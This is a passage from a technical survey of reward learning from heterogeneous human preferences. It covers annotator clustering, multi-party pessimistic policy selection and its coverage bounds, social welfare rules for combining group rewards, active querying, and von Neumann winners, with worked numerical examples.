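Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, applied the idea to 21 annotators of the same summaries. They trained GPT-Neo-1.3B together with a 16-number embedding for each annotator, split the annotators into two groups by these embeddings and fitted a reward to each group. The group rewards predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices correctly, and the pooled reward 52.1%. Shashidhar and colleagues conclude that clustering improves the rewards, but they report no error bars, and all three rewards are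 barely better than guessing.

The groups may also be noise. The most similar pair of annotators that the paper mentions for these embeddings has a cosine similarity of 0.45, on a scale from −1 to 1. Among 21 random vectors of the same dimension, about seven pairs would be more similar than that.

### Choosing the number of types

EM requires the number of types to be set in advance. Maximizing the likelihood of the training data can't determine this number, because adding a type never lowers the best achievable likelihood, since the extra type can copy an existing one. In the experiments above, Chakraborty and colleagues used the true number of groups. Park and colleagues chose two clusters for annotators whose types were unknown, as did Shashidhar and colleagues. Chidambaram and colleagues treat the number as a setting to tune. Their regret results for the personality data list four groups,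 although they simulated only three personalities.

This choice needs care because clustering can produce types in a population that has none. Suppose every annotator is indifferent between A and B and compares them five times, picking at random each time. Hard assignment with two clusters still separates those who happened to pick A more often from the rest, and it fits reward differences of 0.79 and −0.79. The average loss (the negative log-likelihood per comparison) falls from 0.693 with one cluster to 0.621 with two, so the second cluster looks useful, but on new comparisons by the same annotators the two-cluster loss would rise to 0.769. A developer can detect such false types by holding back some of each annotator's comparisons and checking whether the clusters predict them.

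## One policy for several groups: coverage and pessimism

When every comparison has a party label, a developer can skip the clustering and fit a reward to each party. If all parties must share one policy, the developer still has to combine these rewards, and the result may be unreliable when one party supplied little relevant data. Zhong and colleagues first circulated a method with guarantees for this problem in March 2024 and have since revised it.

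The revised method takes n comparisons from each of M parties and outputs one deterministic policy, which always gives the same response to a given prompt. It has four steps.

1. Fit all the parties' rewards jointly by maximum likelihood, assuming a shared low-rank structure.
2. Build a confidence set around each party's estimated reward.
3. Rate each policy by the lowest social welfare it could have if every party's true reward lies in its set.
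4. Choose the policy with the highest rating.

Social welfare here can be the average of the parties' values, the value to the worst-off party, or Nash welfare, which is the geometric mean of the values.

### Fitting the rewards jointly

Party m's reward is θ_m·φ(x,y) + C₀, where θ_m is a vector of d weights. The constant C₀ is the same for all parties and cancels from every comparison. It keeps all values positive, which the geometric mean requires.

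The low-rank assumption is that θ_m = Uα_m, where the matrix U has r orthonormal columns common to all parties and α_m contains r coefficients specific to party m. If the parties differ only in how much they value brevity, warmth and caution, r is 3 even if the model describes each response by 1,000 features. All parties' comparisons help estimate U, but each party keeps its own reward. With 500 parties, separate fits would have 500,000 unknown weights, whereas the joint fit has about 4,500.

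Theorem 3.3 bounds the error for all parties at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, every party's estimate satisfies

‖θ̂_m − θ_m‖_Σm ≤ K √(T/n), where T = r² + (d r² log d)/M + log(M/δ).

Here Σ_m is the average outer product of the feature differences in party m's comparisons. The norm on the left is the root-mean-square error in reward differences over the pairs party m compared. The constant K grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, as in the bound for a single reward.

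Besides linear rewards with known features and a known r, the theorem assumes that

- the parties' coefficient vectors cover all r shared directions, with no direction much weaker than the others,
- all parties' pairs come from one distribution, whose feature differences cover all d directions reasonably well,
- n is well above d + log(M/δ).

It also assumes that the learner finds the exact maximum of the likelihood, which may have several local maxima.

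The proof first bounds the sum of the parties' squared errors by a constant times (Mr + rd log d + log(1/δ))/n. Apart from the logarithms, this matches a count of the unknowns, which are Mr coefficients and about rd entries in U. But most of this total could come from one party. Zhong and colleagues therefore show that the estimated subspace is close to the true one, and that each party's own comparisons then determine its r coefficients well. This step adds another factor of r, which is why T contains r² instead of r.

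#### How many parties make sharing worthwhile

Fitting each party's reward separately would replace T with d + log(M/δ). The table compares the two terms for d = 1,000 and δ = 0.05.

| Parties | Shared dimensions r | T for the joint fit | Term for separate fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3 | 143 | 1,009 |
| 200 | 5 | 897 | 1,008 |
| 500 | 10 | 1,491 | 1,009 |

In the first row, sharing reduces the data needed for a given error bound by a factor of seven. In the second row, it lowers the error bound by only 6%, and in the third, the joint bound is worse than the separate one. Sharing starts to improve the bound at about 63 parties for r = 3, 177 for r = 5 and 770 for r = 10. These figures are rough because the constants in front of the two bounds may differ.

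The condition on n is even more restrictive. With 1,000 features, every party must supply well over 1,000 comparisons, however many other parties there are. The proof uses this condition to show that each Σ_m is within 10% of a common covariance matrix, which is impossible if n is below d because n feature differences cannot span d directions. The theorem therefore covers only parties that could already fit a rough reward on their own, and not a party with 50 comparisons, which would benefit most from sharing. The condition may be needed only for this proof, because a party whose subspace is known has only r coefficients left to estimate.

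The diversity assumption can also exclude small groups. Suppose 500 parties share three directions of taste, but only one party cares about the third. The other 499 parties' comparisons carry no information about that direction, so it has to be estimated among 1,000 features from the lone party's data. In the proof, the error in the subspace is multiplied by √(κ/(Mν)), where ν is the smallest eigenvalue of the average outer product of the coefficient vectors, and κ is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. This factor is about 0.08 if the parties divide evenly among the three directions, but about 16, or 200 times larger, if only one party is in the third. Joint estimation helps minorities whose tastes are new combinations of common ones, but the theorem gives only a weak guarantee for a minority that cares about something nobody else does.

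### A cautious policy for everybody

The confidence set for party m contains every weight vector θ of length at most B with ‖θ − θ̂_m‖_Σm ≤ Γ, where Γ is the error bound K√(T/n). With high probability, all the parties' true weight vectors lie in their respective confidence sets.

Finding the worst case is easy when rewards are linear. Let φ̄ be the average feature vector of a policy's responses. Leaving aside the limit on the length of θ, the policy's lowest plausible value for party m is

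C₀ + θ̂_m·φ̄ − Γ ‖Σ_m^(−1/2) φ̄‖.

The last term penalizes poor coverage. Social welfare increases with every party's value, and each party has its own set, so a policy's lowest plausible welfare is the welfare computed from each party's lowest plausible value.

Theorem 3.4 concerns Nash welfare. With probability at least 1 − δ, the suboptimality of the chosen policy is at most a constant times

C* √(T/n), where C* = max over m of ‖Σ_m^(−1/2) φ̄*‖

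and φ̄* belongs to the policy with the highest true welfare. Theorem 3.8 gives the same bound for the average value and for the value to the worst-off party. The benchmark is always the best deterministic policy, which can be worse than the best randomized one, and the objective has no KL penalty.

To prove these theorems, write J(π) for the true welfare of a policy and Ĵ(π) for its lowest plausible welfare. If π* is the best policy and π̂ the chosen one, then

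J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The middle bracket is at most zero because π̂ has the highest Ĵ. The last is at most zero because the true rewards lie in the confidence sets, so the worst-case welfare cannot exceed the true welfare. That leaves the first bracket, which is how far the pessimistic estimate falls below the best policy's true welfare. For each party, the true weights and the worst-case weights are both within Γ of the estimate, so by Cauchy–Schwarz the party's values under the two differ by at most 2Γ‖Σ_m^(−1/2) φ̄*‖. Zhong and colleagues then bound the difference in welfare by a constant times the largest of these differences. As with a single reward, only the best policy needs good coverage, because poor coverage can only lower another policy's rating.

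Steps 3 and 4 are much harder for a language model than for a short list of policies, since each candidate policy has its own worst case. Zhong and colleagues suggest alternating gradient steps on the policy and the rewards. Wu and colleagues prefer the plain estimate, partly because of the computation such optimization requires, and the plain estimate suffices for a single reward with a KL penalty. It probably also suffices for the average value, because maximizing that value with a KL penalty amounts to training on one average reward. Wu and colleagues' theorems do not cover the value to the worst-off party.

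### Coverage party by party

A small example shows how much coverage can differ between parties. Suppose responses have two features, and the two responses in each comparison differ by one unit in one feature or in neither. One party's comparisons are split evenly between the features, so its covariance matrix is diag(0.5, 0.5). In the other party's data, 90% of pairs differ in the first feature, 1% in the second and 9% in neither, so its covariance matrix is diag(0.9, 0.01). The best policy has average features (0.5, 0.5).

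| Covariance | Calculation | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| diag(0.5, 0.5) | √(0.25/0.5 + 0.25/0.5) | 1.0 |
| diag(0.9, 0.01) | √(0.25/0.9 + 0.25/0.01) | 5.0 |
| Average of the two | √(0.25/0.7 + 0.25/0.255) | 1.16 |

The error bound is proportional to the coefficient divided by √n, so the poorly covered party needs about 25 times as much data for the same precision. If each party supplies 1,000 comparisons, only 10 of this party's involve the second feature. A developer who computed coverage from the combined data would get 1.16 and see no problem, because the other party supplies many comparisons involving that feature. But those comparisons can't be used to estimate how much the poorly covered party values it.

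The difference can change which policy a cautious learner chooses. Suppose both parties' estimated weights are 1.17 and 0.83, and Γ is 0.1. Response A has features (0.5, 0.5) and response B has features (0.6, 0). The table leaves out C₀.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated value for each party | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Lowest plausible value, well-covered party | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Lowest plausible value, poorly covered party | 0.50 | 0.64 |
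| Average of the two lowest values | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Lowest value computed from the averaged covariance | 0.88 | 0.63 |

A learner that protects the worst-off party chooses B, because the data don't rule out that the poorly covered party slightly dislikes the second feature. A learner that maximizes the average chooses A. The learner that protects the worst-off party would also choose A if it used the averaged covariance.

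#### Why the bound takes the maximum

When welfare is the worst-off party's value, the bound must in general depend on the largest coverage coefficient among the parties. If every party but one is sure to be well off under any policy, welfare equals the remaining party's value, so the lower bound that Zhu and colleagues proved for a single reward applies with that party's coverage coefficient. But a bound based on the largest coefficient can be too cautious in particular cases. If a poorly covered party is clearly better off than the others under the best policy, even at its lowest plausible value, uncertainty about its value does not affect welfare.

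When the objective is the average value, the proof first averages the parties' errors and then replaces each one with the largest. Without the replacement, the bound would use the average coefficient. With 99 parties at 1.0 and one at 5.0, the average is 1.04, so the bound would require about 8% more data than with perfect balance, instead of 25 times as much. A weighted average would work the same way, with each party's coefficient multiplied by its weight. Such a bound is a poor guide to how well the policy serves the poorly covered party, whose own error remains five times as large.

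Nash welfare lies between these two cases. A small error in one party's value changes the geometric mean in inverse proportion to that value, so errors matter most for parties with low values. If C₀ is large, all values are similar and the average coefficient is again a good guide.

#### Unequal datasets and unequal pairs

If parties supply different numbers of comparisons, Zhong and colleagues replace n with the smallest number. The resulting bound is valid but looser than necessary. Suppose the well-covered party supplies 1,000 comparisons and the poorly covered one 25,000. Dividing each party's coefficient by the square root of its own sample size gives 0.032 for both, so their values are about equally uncertain. Combining the larger coefficient with the smaller sample gives 0.16, five times too large. A developer should therefore compare parties by the ratio of coefficient to √n, not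 by either number alone.

The theorems as stated do not apply to parties with very different coverage. They assume that everyone's pairs come from the same distribution, and the proof keeps every Σ_m within 10% of a common matrix. The parties' coefficients can then differ by at most a factor of 1.11, compared with five in the example. Fitting each party's reward separately removes this restriction, because the single-reward confidence bound applies to each party with its own covariance and the three-bracket argument still holds. The guarantee is weaker, however, with a term of about d in place of T.

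A shared structure might compensate for poor coverage. Suppose the learner knows that every party's weights are proportional to (1, 1), so that r is 1. The comparisons on the first feature then also determine how much a party values the second. The poorly covered party's coefficient falls from 5.0 to 1.05 when measured within this one-dimensional subspace. The published bound does not include this benefit, because its coefficient uses all d directions. In practice the learner would have to estimate the subspace, and a wrong estimate would make the party's value look more certain than it is.

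### The lower bound

Zhong and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a loss in Nash welfare below a constant times

C √(r/n)

across all problems whose coverage coefficient is at most C. The theorem requires r > 6, C ≥ 2 and n to be at least of order rC². It adapts the hard case that Zhu and colleagues built for one reward. Each prompt has a response that is slightly better or slightly worse than a familiar alternative, but only a share 2/C² of the comparisons involve it. At C = 10 this is 2% of the data.

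The proof constructs a problem with M parties by giving them all the same reward and the same dataset, including the same choices. The learner therefore sees only n distinct comparisons instead of Mn. The result shows that poor coverage and the r unknown coefficients cause error that no algorithm can avoid. It does not measure how much disagreement adds to that error, since the parties all agree. The identical datasets also violate the upper bounds' assumption that datasets are independent.

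If the number of parties, M, is well above d log d and δ is moderate, r² dominates T, and the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about √r. Zhong and colleagues relate this gap to an open problem in estimating shared representations. The gap is wider when there are fewer parties than d log d, which is about 6,900 for d = 1,000. With that d, r = 9 and 500 parties, T is about 1,209, so the upper bound is about 12 times the lower one even if the constants are equal.

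### A simulation with 24 parties

Zhong and colleagues tested the method on a small artificial problem with three prompts and nine responses to each. They divided 24 parties into three clusters of eight. Each cluster valued one of three features, and the strength of this preference varied by up to 5% within the cluster. Another 21 features affected nobody's reward, so d was 24 and r was 3. Every party compared eight of the responses to each prompt with the ninth. Half of the parties supplied n comparisons and the other half 2n, with n ranging from 150 to 3,000. They repeated the experiment 100 times for each value of n.

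They compared the joint method with separate fits for each party and with two pooled rewards, one weighting every comparison equally and the other weighting every party equally. Each method chose among all 729 deterministic policies. The joint method had the lowest average loss in Nash welfare at every sample size. Separate fits improved with more data but remained worse than the joint method, and both pooled rewards had a loss that more data did not remove. Weighting the parties equally didn't help because pooling still discards the information about which party holds which preferences.

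The remaining loss can be calculated from the published rewards. Even with unlimited data, the pooled reward ranks a compromise response first for every prompt, because that response wins 84% of its comparisons with the ninth response, while each cluster's favourite wins about 74%. The policy with the highest Nash welfare instead gives each cluster its favourite response on one of the three prompts. This raises the average reward, excluding C₀, from 0.67 to 0.72 and the worst-off cluster's reward from 0.50 to 0.58. Because C₀ is 8.5 in the simulation, Nash welfare is only slightly lower for the pooled policy (9.17) than for the best one (9.22).

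The estimation errors isolate the effect of the shared structure. They are root-mean-square errors over parties, measured with the common covariance.

| Comparisons n | Joint fit | Separate fits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.399 | 0.622 | 1.6 |
| 3,000 | 0.119 | 0.225 | 1.9 |

Theorem 3.3 does not imply this advantage. In the simulation, T is about 44 and the corresponding term for separate fits is about 30, so the joint method has the worse bound. Counting free parameters gives a more accurate prediction. The joint fit has 135 and the separate fits have 576, which suggests that the errors should differ by a factor of about 2.1. The theorem's extra factor of r and its logarithm seem to make the bound much too loose at this scale, and sharing may help with fewer parties than the table of bounds suggested.

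The simulation provides less evidence about pessimism. All three baselines maximize estimated rewards without pessimism, while every version of the joint method uses it, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of pessimism from the effect of sharing data across groups. The researchers also checked the size of the confidence sets against the true rewards, which a developer would not know. With the constant K set to 2.4, all 24 true rewards lay within their sets in 99.15% of runs on average, above the 95% target. The paper gives K as 2.6 in one place and calls 2.4 the main choice in another.

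Every party compared the same kinds of pairs in equal proportions, so the experiment does not test uneven coverage either. The three clusters were the same size, which satisfies the diversity assumption almost perfectly. A harder test would include a cluster of one or two parties and give those parties few comparisons involving the responses they care about.

### Protecting a particular group

A developer may want to guarantee one group a minimum expected reward instead of maximizing a measure of welfare. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) maximizes a target population's expected reward minus a KL penalty, while requiring a protected group's expected reward to reach a set minimum. The best policy has the usual exponential form with the reward r₁ + λr₂, where r₁ is the target population's reward function, r₂ is the protected group's, and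 λ is a multiplier that rises until the policy meets the minimum. Since λ is a single number, finding it is much easier than searching over policies.

Their analysis gives an error margin for each policy and group, equal to the confidence radius times the coverage norm of the policy's average features. A developer can use this margin to certify that a policy meets the minimum. In the example with two parties, suppose the poorly covered party must get at least 0.6. Response A has an estimated value of 1.00 for this party, but its lowest plausible value is 0.50, so the developer cannot certify it. If this party had the other party's coverage, the lowest plausible value would be 0.90 and the response would pass.

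Latham and Moharrami let both groups label the same pairs, so the groups have the same covariance matrix and, by this measure, the same coverage. They warn that coverage can still be poor for both. Even if the reference policy gives every response some probability, the margin is wide in directions along which the data rarely vary. Their guarantee also holds only on average over prompts.

Groups that label the same pairs can still provide different amounts of information about their rewards. The information in one comparison is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of picking the first response. In the running example, this is 0.105 for the majority and 0.018 for the minority, so it takes about six times as many comparisons to estimate the minority's reward difference with the same standard error as the majority's. The covariance matrix does not include this effect, which enters the bounds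 only through the constant for the flattest part of the logistic curve.

The largest coverage coefficient also appears in the analysis by Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They fit a reward to each of k labelers separately, combine the plausible weights by taking medians, and choose a policy pessimistically. Up to logarithmic factors, the loss in average value is at most of order

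√(d/k) + (largest coverage coefficient) × k √(d/n).

Recruiting more labelers reduces the first term but increases the second. If the number of labelers doubles, each must provide four times as many comparisons to keep the second term constant. The theorem also requires the average feature vectors of the available policies to fill a box.

The median is meant to discourage people from misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, in the worst case, a single strategic labeler can reduce the welfare achieved by the method of Zhong and colleagues to almost nothing, even with plenty of data. The labeler does this by claiming a strong preference about a feature that nobody cares about. Their own method limits the gain from such claims, but only if each labeler's data cover every policy well. Good coverage of the best policy is enough when everyone is honest, but a labeler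 who lies can steer the learner towards any policy that the data leave uncertain.

### Choosing whom to ask next

A developer can compute coverage before collecting any labels, because Σ_m depends on the pairs being compared and not on the annotators' choices. The developer can therefore find gaps early and fill them with relatively few comparisons. In the example with 1,000 comparisons per party, the poorly covered party would need about 24,300 more comparisons of the usual mix to reach the other party's precision. If all its new comparisons involved the second feature, about 340 would be enough.

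The calculation depends on the best policy's features, which the developer doesn't know at the start. One solution is to collect a first batch, estimate a policy and then collect more pairs where the data covers that policy poorly. Another is to choose pairs in advance that give later rounds good coverage, whatever their results. For a single reward, *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that a developer can compute such a sampling scheme fully before training. A natural extension would apply the scheme to each party separately, but each party would then have to label its own full set of pairs.

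Most research on active learning studies which pair to show next. A common criterion, D-optimality, chooses comparisons that maximize the determinant of the information matrix, which shrinks the volume of the confidence ellipsoid. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) points out that earlier designs of this kind mainly have worst-case guarantees. It proposes a criterion for which the number of labels needed adapts to the difficulty of the problem, but it does not address which annotator to ask.

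Liu and colleagues describe designs that choose the comparison and the annotator together. These designs usually give each annotator a rationality parameter, which measures how consistently the person chooses. If the annotators also share one reward, as this model normally assumes, the design can send a question to whoever answers it most reliably. This is efficient when annotators differ only in consistency, but it can leave gaps in coverage when their reward functions differ. In the example, the two parties together have 510 comparisons on the second feature, so a single information matrix would show no shortage and give no reason to ask the poorly covered party in particular.

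A D-optimal design would query the poorly covered party first if the developer kept a separate information matrix for each party and added up the logarithms of their determinants. One more comparison on the second feature would raise this total by 0.095 if it came from the poorly covered party and by 0.002 if it came from the other. However, the design would still treat all directions of uncertainty as equally important, including those that do not affect the choice of policy. To protect the worst-off party, a developer would do better to query whichever party has the widest margin among those who might be worst off under the policies still being considered.

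How much such designs would help with real people is uncertain. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested several active methods on simulated control tasks. With synthetic labels from a single consistent source, the paper's own active method matched or beat the others on most tasks. With crowd-sourced human labels, no method did better with actively chosen questions than with random ones, and none of the learned rewards predicted the choices well. The paper's method assumes a single annotator, so unmodelled disagreement within the crowd may be part of the reason.

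## Rules for combining the groups' rewards

Even with a separate reward for each party, a developer who wants one policy has to decide when one party's gain outweighs another's loss. Let V_u(π) be the expected reward of type u under policy π, and w_u the type's share of the population. A social welfare function turns these values into one number to maximize. Three are standard:

- The utilitarian rule maximizes the average value, Σ_u w_u V_u(π).
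- The Nash rule maximizes the geometric mean, Π_u V_u(π)^(w_u), which requires positive values.
- The egalitarian or max-min rule maximizes the value of the worst-off type, min_u V_u(π).

Zhong and colleagues give every party the same weight. If each annotator counts as a party, this weights each type by its share of the annotators.

### Two families of rules

All three rules belong to the isoelastic family, W_α = (Σ_u w_u V_u^α)^(1/α) with α ≤ 1. Setting α = 1 gives the average, the limit at α = 0 gives the geometric mean, and the limit at −∞ gives the minimum. Park and colleagues use a family with exponentials instead and apply it to the rewards of a single response y:

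Agg_α(y) = (1/α) log Σ_u w_u exp(α r_u(y)).

For Agg_α, α = 0 gives the average reward, while very negative values of α approach the lowest reward and very positive ones the highest. Agg_α is the logarithm of W_α applied to the exponentials of the rewards. The same α can give different rules in the two families, so α = 0 is the Nash rule for W_α but the utilitarian rule for Agg_α.

In the running example, 60% of annotators value A two points above B, and 40% value it four points below B. In the table, B's reward is zero for both types of annotator, and training uses β = 1 and a uniform reference policy.

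| α | Combined reward of A | Probability of A after training |
|---|---|---|
| −∞ (egalitarian) | −4.00 | 1.8% |
| −1 | −3.09 | 4.4% |
| 0 (utilitarian) | −0.40 | 40.1% |
| 1 | 1.49 | 81.6% |
| ∞ | 2.00 | 88.1% |

Park and colleagues justify the family with six axioms. One of them, the Pigou–Dalton principle, requires that moving reward from a better-off person to a worse-off one never lowers welfare. The family meets this requirement only when α ≤ 0. When α is positive, the exponential makes welfare higher for more unequal rewards, so the last two rows of the table do not meet the axiom.

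The families also differ in when they combine the rewards. Zhong and colleagues average each party's reward over the policy's responses before combining, whereas Agg_α combines the rewards for each response separately. Suppose each type's less preferred response has reward zero. The lowest reward is then zero for both A and B, so the egalitarian version of Agg_α ranks them equally. If the rewards are averaged first, a policy that outputs A two-thirds of the time is better than either response alone, because it gives both types an expected reward of 1.33.

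### What the choice of rule does to the bounds

Park and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.1 that the rule affects the error bound only through a constant. Their method fits all N people's rewards jointly from N_p comparisons each, using k shared features, and then chooses a policy pessimistically. Leaving out constants of the logistic curve and a small regularization term, the suboptimality measured by Agg_α is at most

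√c_α × (coverage coefficient) × √( (k + log(N/δ))/N_p + kL/(N N_p) ),

where L measures the size of the class of rewards on a logarithmic scale and c_α depends on α. Theorem 4.2 gives a lower bound of a constant times Λ√(k/N_p) for problems whose coverage coefficient is at most Λ, and it holds for every α. This is plausible because if everyone has the same reward, Agg_α returns that reward whatever α is. The rule therefore changes which policy counts as best, but the error still falls as 1/√N_p.

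When person i's reward r_i for a response changes slightly, the combined reward Agg_α changes by exp(αr_i)/Σ_j exp(αr_j) times as much. These weights are positive and add up to one, so the error in the combined reward never exceeds the largest error in any one person's reward.

The constant can still matter. In the running example, the minority's reward for A has 40% of the weight at α = 0 and 99.6% at α = −1. The minority's reward is also harder to estimate. If each type supplies the same number of comparisons, estimating A's combined reward with a given standard error takes about 4.5 times as many comparisons at α = −1 as at α = 0.

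Zhong and colleagues' error bound is also the same for all three rules, but they prove in addition that the Nash rule is approximately Pareto efficient. With high probability, no other deterministic policy is at least as good for every party while giving some party 1 + τ times its value under the learned policy, where τ is at most of order M times the error bound for M parties. The factor M appears because raising one of M values by 10% raises their geometric mean by only about 10%/M. These percentages are of values that include C₀, a constant that keeps them all positive. Their simulation uses C₀ = 8.5, so a 10% improvement for one party means nearly a full point of reward.

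### Rewards have no common zero

Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so the zero point of each person's reward is arbitrary. Moving it doesn't affect which policy is best under the utilitarian rule, because adding a constant to one person's reward adds the same amount to the value of every policy. It can change which policy is best under the other rules. The next table applies the max-min rule to expected values in the running example, again with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy.

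| Where each type's reward is zero | Probability of A under max-min | Under the utilitarian rule |
|---|---|---|
| Response B | 1.8% | 40.1% |
| The type's better response | 33.3% | 40.1% |
| The reference policy's average | 50.0% | 40.1% |
| The type's worse response | 66.7% | 40.1% |
| Response A | 88.1% | 40.1% |

The first row is the minority's own optimal policy and the last is the majority's. All five rows fit the same comparisons equally well. Measuring everybody's gain from the reference policy blocks any change here, because every move away from that policy makes one type worse off. Park and colleagues describe Agg_α as independent of translation, which is true only when everyone's reward shifts by the same amount.

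Nash welfare has the same problem. Suppose one policy gives two parties the values 0.5 and 4, and another gives both 1.9. The geometric means are 1.41 and 1.90, so the Nash rule ranks the equal policy higher. Adding 10 to every value changes the means to 12.12 and 11.90, which puts the unequal policy first. The order reverses once the added constant exceeds 2.3. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that different choices of C₀ can lead to different optimal policies, and their guarantees hold for whichever C₀ the developer fixes.

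They also recommend the Nash rule because multiplying one party's values by a constant does not change its choice. A fixed C₀ removes this advantage. In the running example, suppose each type's worse response has value C and there is no KL penalty. The Nash policy then outputs A with probability 0.6 − 0.05C, until that reaches zero. At C = 0 the probability is 60%, however strong either type's preference is. At C = 10 it is 10%, but halving the minority's reward difference raises it to 100%. As C grows, Nash welfare behaves increasingly like the utilitarian average. Nash's bargaining solution avoids this dependence on scale by subtracting a reference value for each party, but someone then has to choose the reference values.

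### Strong preferences and consistent annotators

The utilitarian rule needs no common zero, but it does need a common scale. Suppose annotator i picks a over b with probability

σ(λ_i (r_i(a) − r_i(b))),

where λ_i measures how consistently the person chooses. The picks determine only the product of λ_i and the reward difference. In the running example, the products are 2 for the majority and −4 for the minority. If everyone is equally consistent, the minority cares twice as much, and B has the higher average reward. But perhaps both types care equally, with differences of 1 and −1, and the minority is twice as consistent. The average difference is then 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 in favour of A. A becomes the better response as soon as the minority's λ is more than a third larger than the majority's.

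Asking the same question again does not help, because the answers still depend on the same product. The developer has to add one of several possible assumptions.

Many models let λ_i vary between annotators but give everyone the same reward. If we know which annotator made each comparison, the data determine the reward up to a constant and a common scale, and also the ratios between the annotators' λ_i. The model is testable because it requires everyone's log-odds to be proportional. It fits badly when annotators' preferences conflict. If λ_i cannot be negative, the best fit to the running example puts B above A, matches the minority's choices exactly, and sets λ_i to zero for the majority. This treats 60% of the annotators as guessing because the other 40% are more consistent. The average loss is 0.45, compared with 0.50 if the minority is treated as guessing instead.

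Random guessing is another kind of noise, and it is easier to identify. Suppose a person sometimes picks at random without reading the question, but otherwise follows a Bradley–Terry model. If this happens 10% of the time and the person's rewards for three responses are 4, 2 and 0, the log-odds are 1.68 for each neighbouring pair and 2.65 for the outer pair. Without guessing, the log-odds for the outer pair would equal the sum for the two neighbouring pairs, which here is 3.36. The rate of guessing can be estimated from the shortfall, provided that the person compares all three pairs often enough and has strong preferences about some of them. The estimate corrects the reward differences for guessing, but λ_i is still unknown.

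A developer can also fix the scale with calibration questions, for example by assuming that everyone prefers a correct answer to an incorrect one by the same amount. The log-odds on those questions then give each person's λ_i relative to the others. Alternatively, the developer can rescale each person's rewards to run from 0 to 1. With only two responses, this amounts to a majority vote, so A wins in the running example. Both options replace the missing information with a judgement about how much each person's preferences should count, and comparison data cannot disprove that judgement.

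### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues adopt the egalitarian rule in their max-min method. Once each group has a fitted reward, they look for the policy that maximizes

min_u E_π[r_u] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Training alternates between estimating each group's expected reward under the current policy and updating the policy to raise the lowest one. In the running example, with each group's worse response set at zero, the uniform reference policy gives the majority 1 point and the minority 2, so the first updates raise the probability of A. Once that probability passes two-thirds, the minority has the lower expected reward and the updates reverse direction. The probability settles near two-thirds if the updates become small enough.

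This procedure in effect searches for weights on the groups. For fixed weights v_u that sum to one, the best policy has the usual exponential form with the reward Σ_u v_u r_u. The max-min policy uses the weights that minimize the average of β log Z(x), where Z(x) is that policy's normalizing constant. Finding them is a convex problem with one fewer unknown than there are groups. In the example, the majority's weight is 0.78. The calculation does not use the groups' shares of the population, so a group of 1% is treated the same as a group of 99%. No other policy with the same KL penalty gives its worst-off group more reward.

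That protection can greatly reduce everyone else's reward. Suppose 99% of people value A at 3 and B at 1, while 1% value A at 0 and B at 0.2. Without a KL penalty, the max-min policy always outputs B. Compared with always outputting A, each person in the small group gains 0.2 points and everyone else loses 2.

Estimation error makes the objection stronger. Suppose ten groups are equally well off under a policy, and the developer estimates the policy's value with a standard error of 0.1 for nine groups and 0.5 for the tenth. The tenth group then appears worst off about 38% of the time, instead of the 10% expected with equal standard errors. Pessimism makes this bias systematic, because it further lowers the rating of a poorly covered group. In the earlier example with two parties, the learner gave up the better response only because one party had few relevant comparisons.

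An egalitarian can reply that the rule is meant for cases like the first, where the 1% are badly off whichever response is chosen and everyone else is not. That reply depends on where the zero of each group's reward scale is set. If the small group's reward were 5 points higher for both responses, the rule would choose A. Without an independent reason to believe that the group is worst off, its claim to priority rests on the convention used to set the zeros.

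A softer rule limits how much the majority must give up. With population weights, Agg_α chooses A in this example unless α is below about −5. A developer can also guarantee each group a minimum reward and maximize the average subject to that constraint, as in Latham and Moharrami's constrained method, though the minimum again requires a zero point for the rewards. To address the objection about estimation more directly, a developer can collect more comparisons from whichever group appears worst off, or estimate that group's reward jointly with the others.

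None of these replies settles which groups deserve protection. A max-min rule could let a small group with cruel preferences dictate the outcome. Zhong and colleagues don't model how to choose the parties, weight them or decide which of their preferences are admissible.

### Preferences that no reward represents

A party may prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. No reward function can represent such a cycle, so none of the rules above applies. Here Zhong and colleagues use the von Neumann winner, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, which is also the solution used in Nash learning from human feedback. They compute it from a fixed dataset and average over labelled parties. Their method takes four steps for each prompt.

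1. Estimate each party's margin for each pair, which is its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of comparisons. A pair that the party never compared gets a margin of zero.
2. Average the margins over parties, with equal weights, to get a matrix N.
3. Subtract a penalty from each entry off the diagonal, B(a,b) = √(2 log(4MSA²/δ)/n_ab), where there are M parties, S prompts and A responses, and n_ab is the smallest number of times any party compared a with b (or 1 if that number is zero).
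4. Find the probabilities p that maximize the worst-case margin min_q pᵀ(N − B)q over all rival policies q.

The last step is a zero-sum game, which linear programming solves quickly. For example, suppose there is enough data to make the penalty negligible, and that response a beats b 60% of the time, b beats c 70% of the time, and c beats a 80% of the time. The winner outputs a with probability 1/3, b with probability 1/2, and c with probability 1/6. It wins exactly half of its comparisons against each response.

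When two equally weighted parties follow Bradley–Terry models, this method and the utilitarian rule both choose the response with the higher average reward, because two reward differences are always symmetric around their mean. With three parties, the two rules can disagree. If the parties' reward differences between a and b are 2, 2 and −5, a wins 59% of comparisons although b has the higher average reward.

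By Theorem 4.1 of Zhong and colleagues, with probability at least 1 − δ no rival beats the learned policy by a margin of more than

ε = 8A log(4MSA²/δ) √(C*/n).

The coverage coefficient C* compares how often a pair of responses arises when the true winner is matched against a rival with how often that pair appears in the data. With ten responses to one prompt and all pairs equally common, C* is 45 if a single response is the true winner. Margins never exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 1. With ten parties and δ = 0.05, this requires about 37 million comparisons per party. Under uniform sampling, C* grows roughly as A², where A is the number of responses, so the required number of comparisons grows as A⁴.

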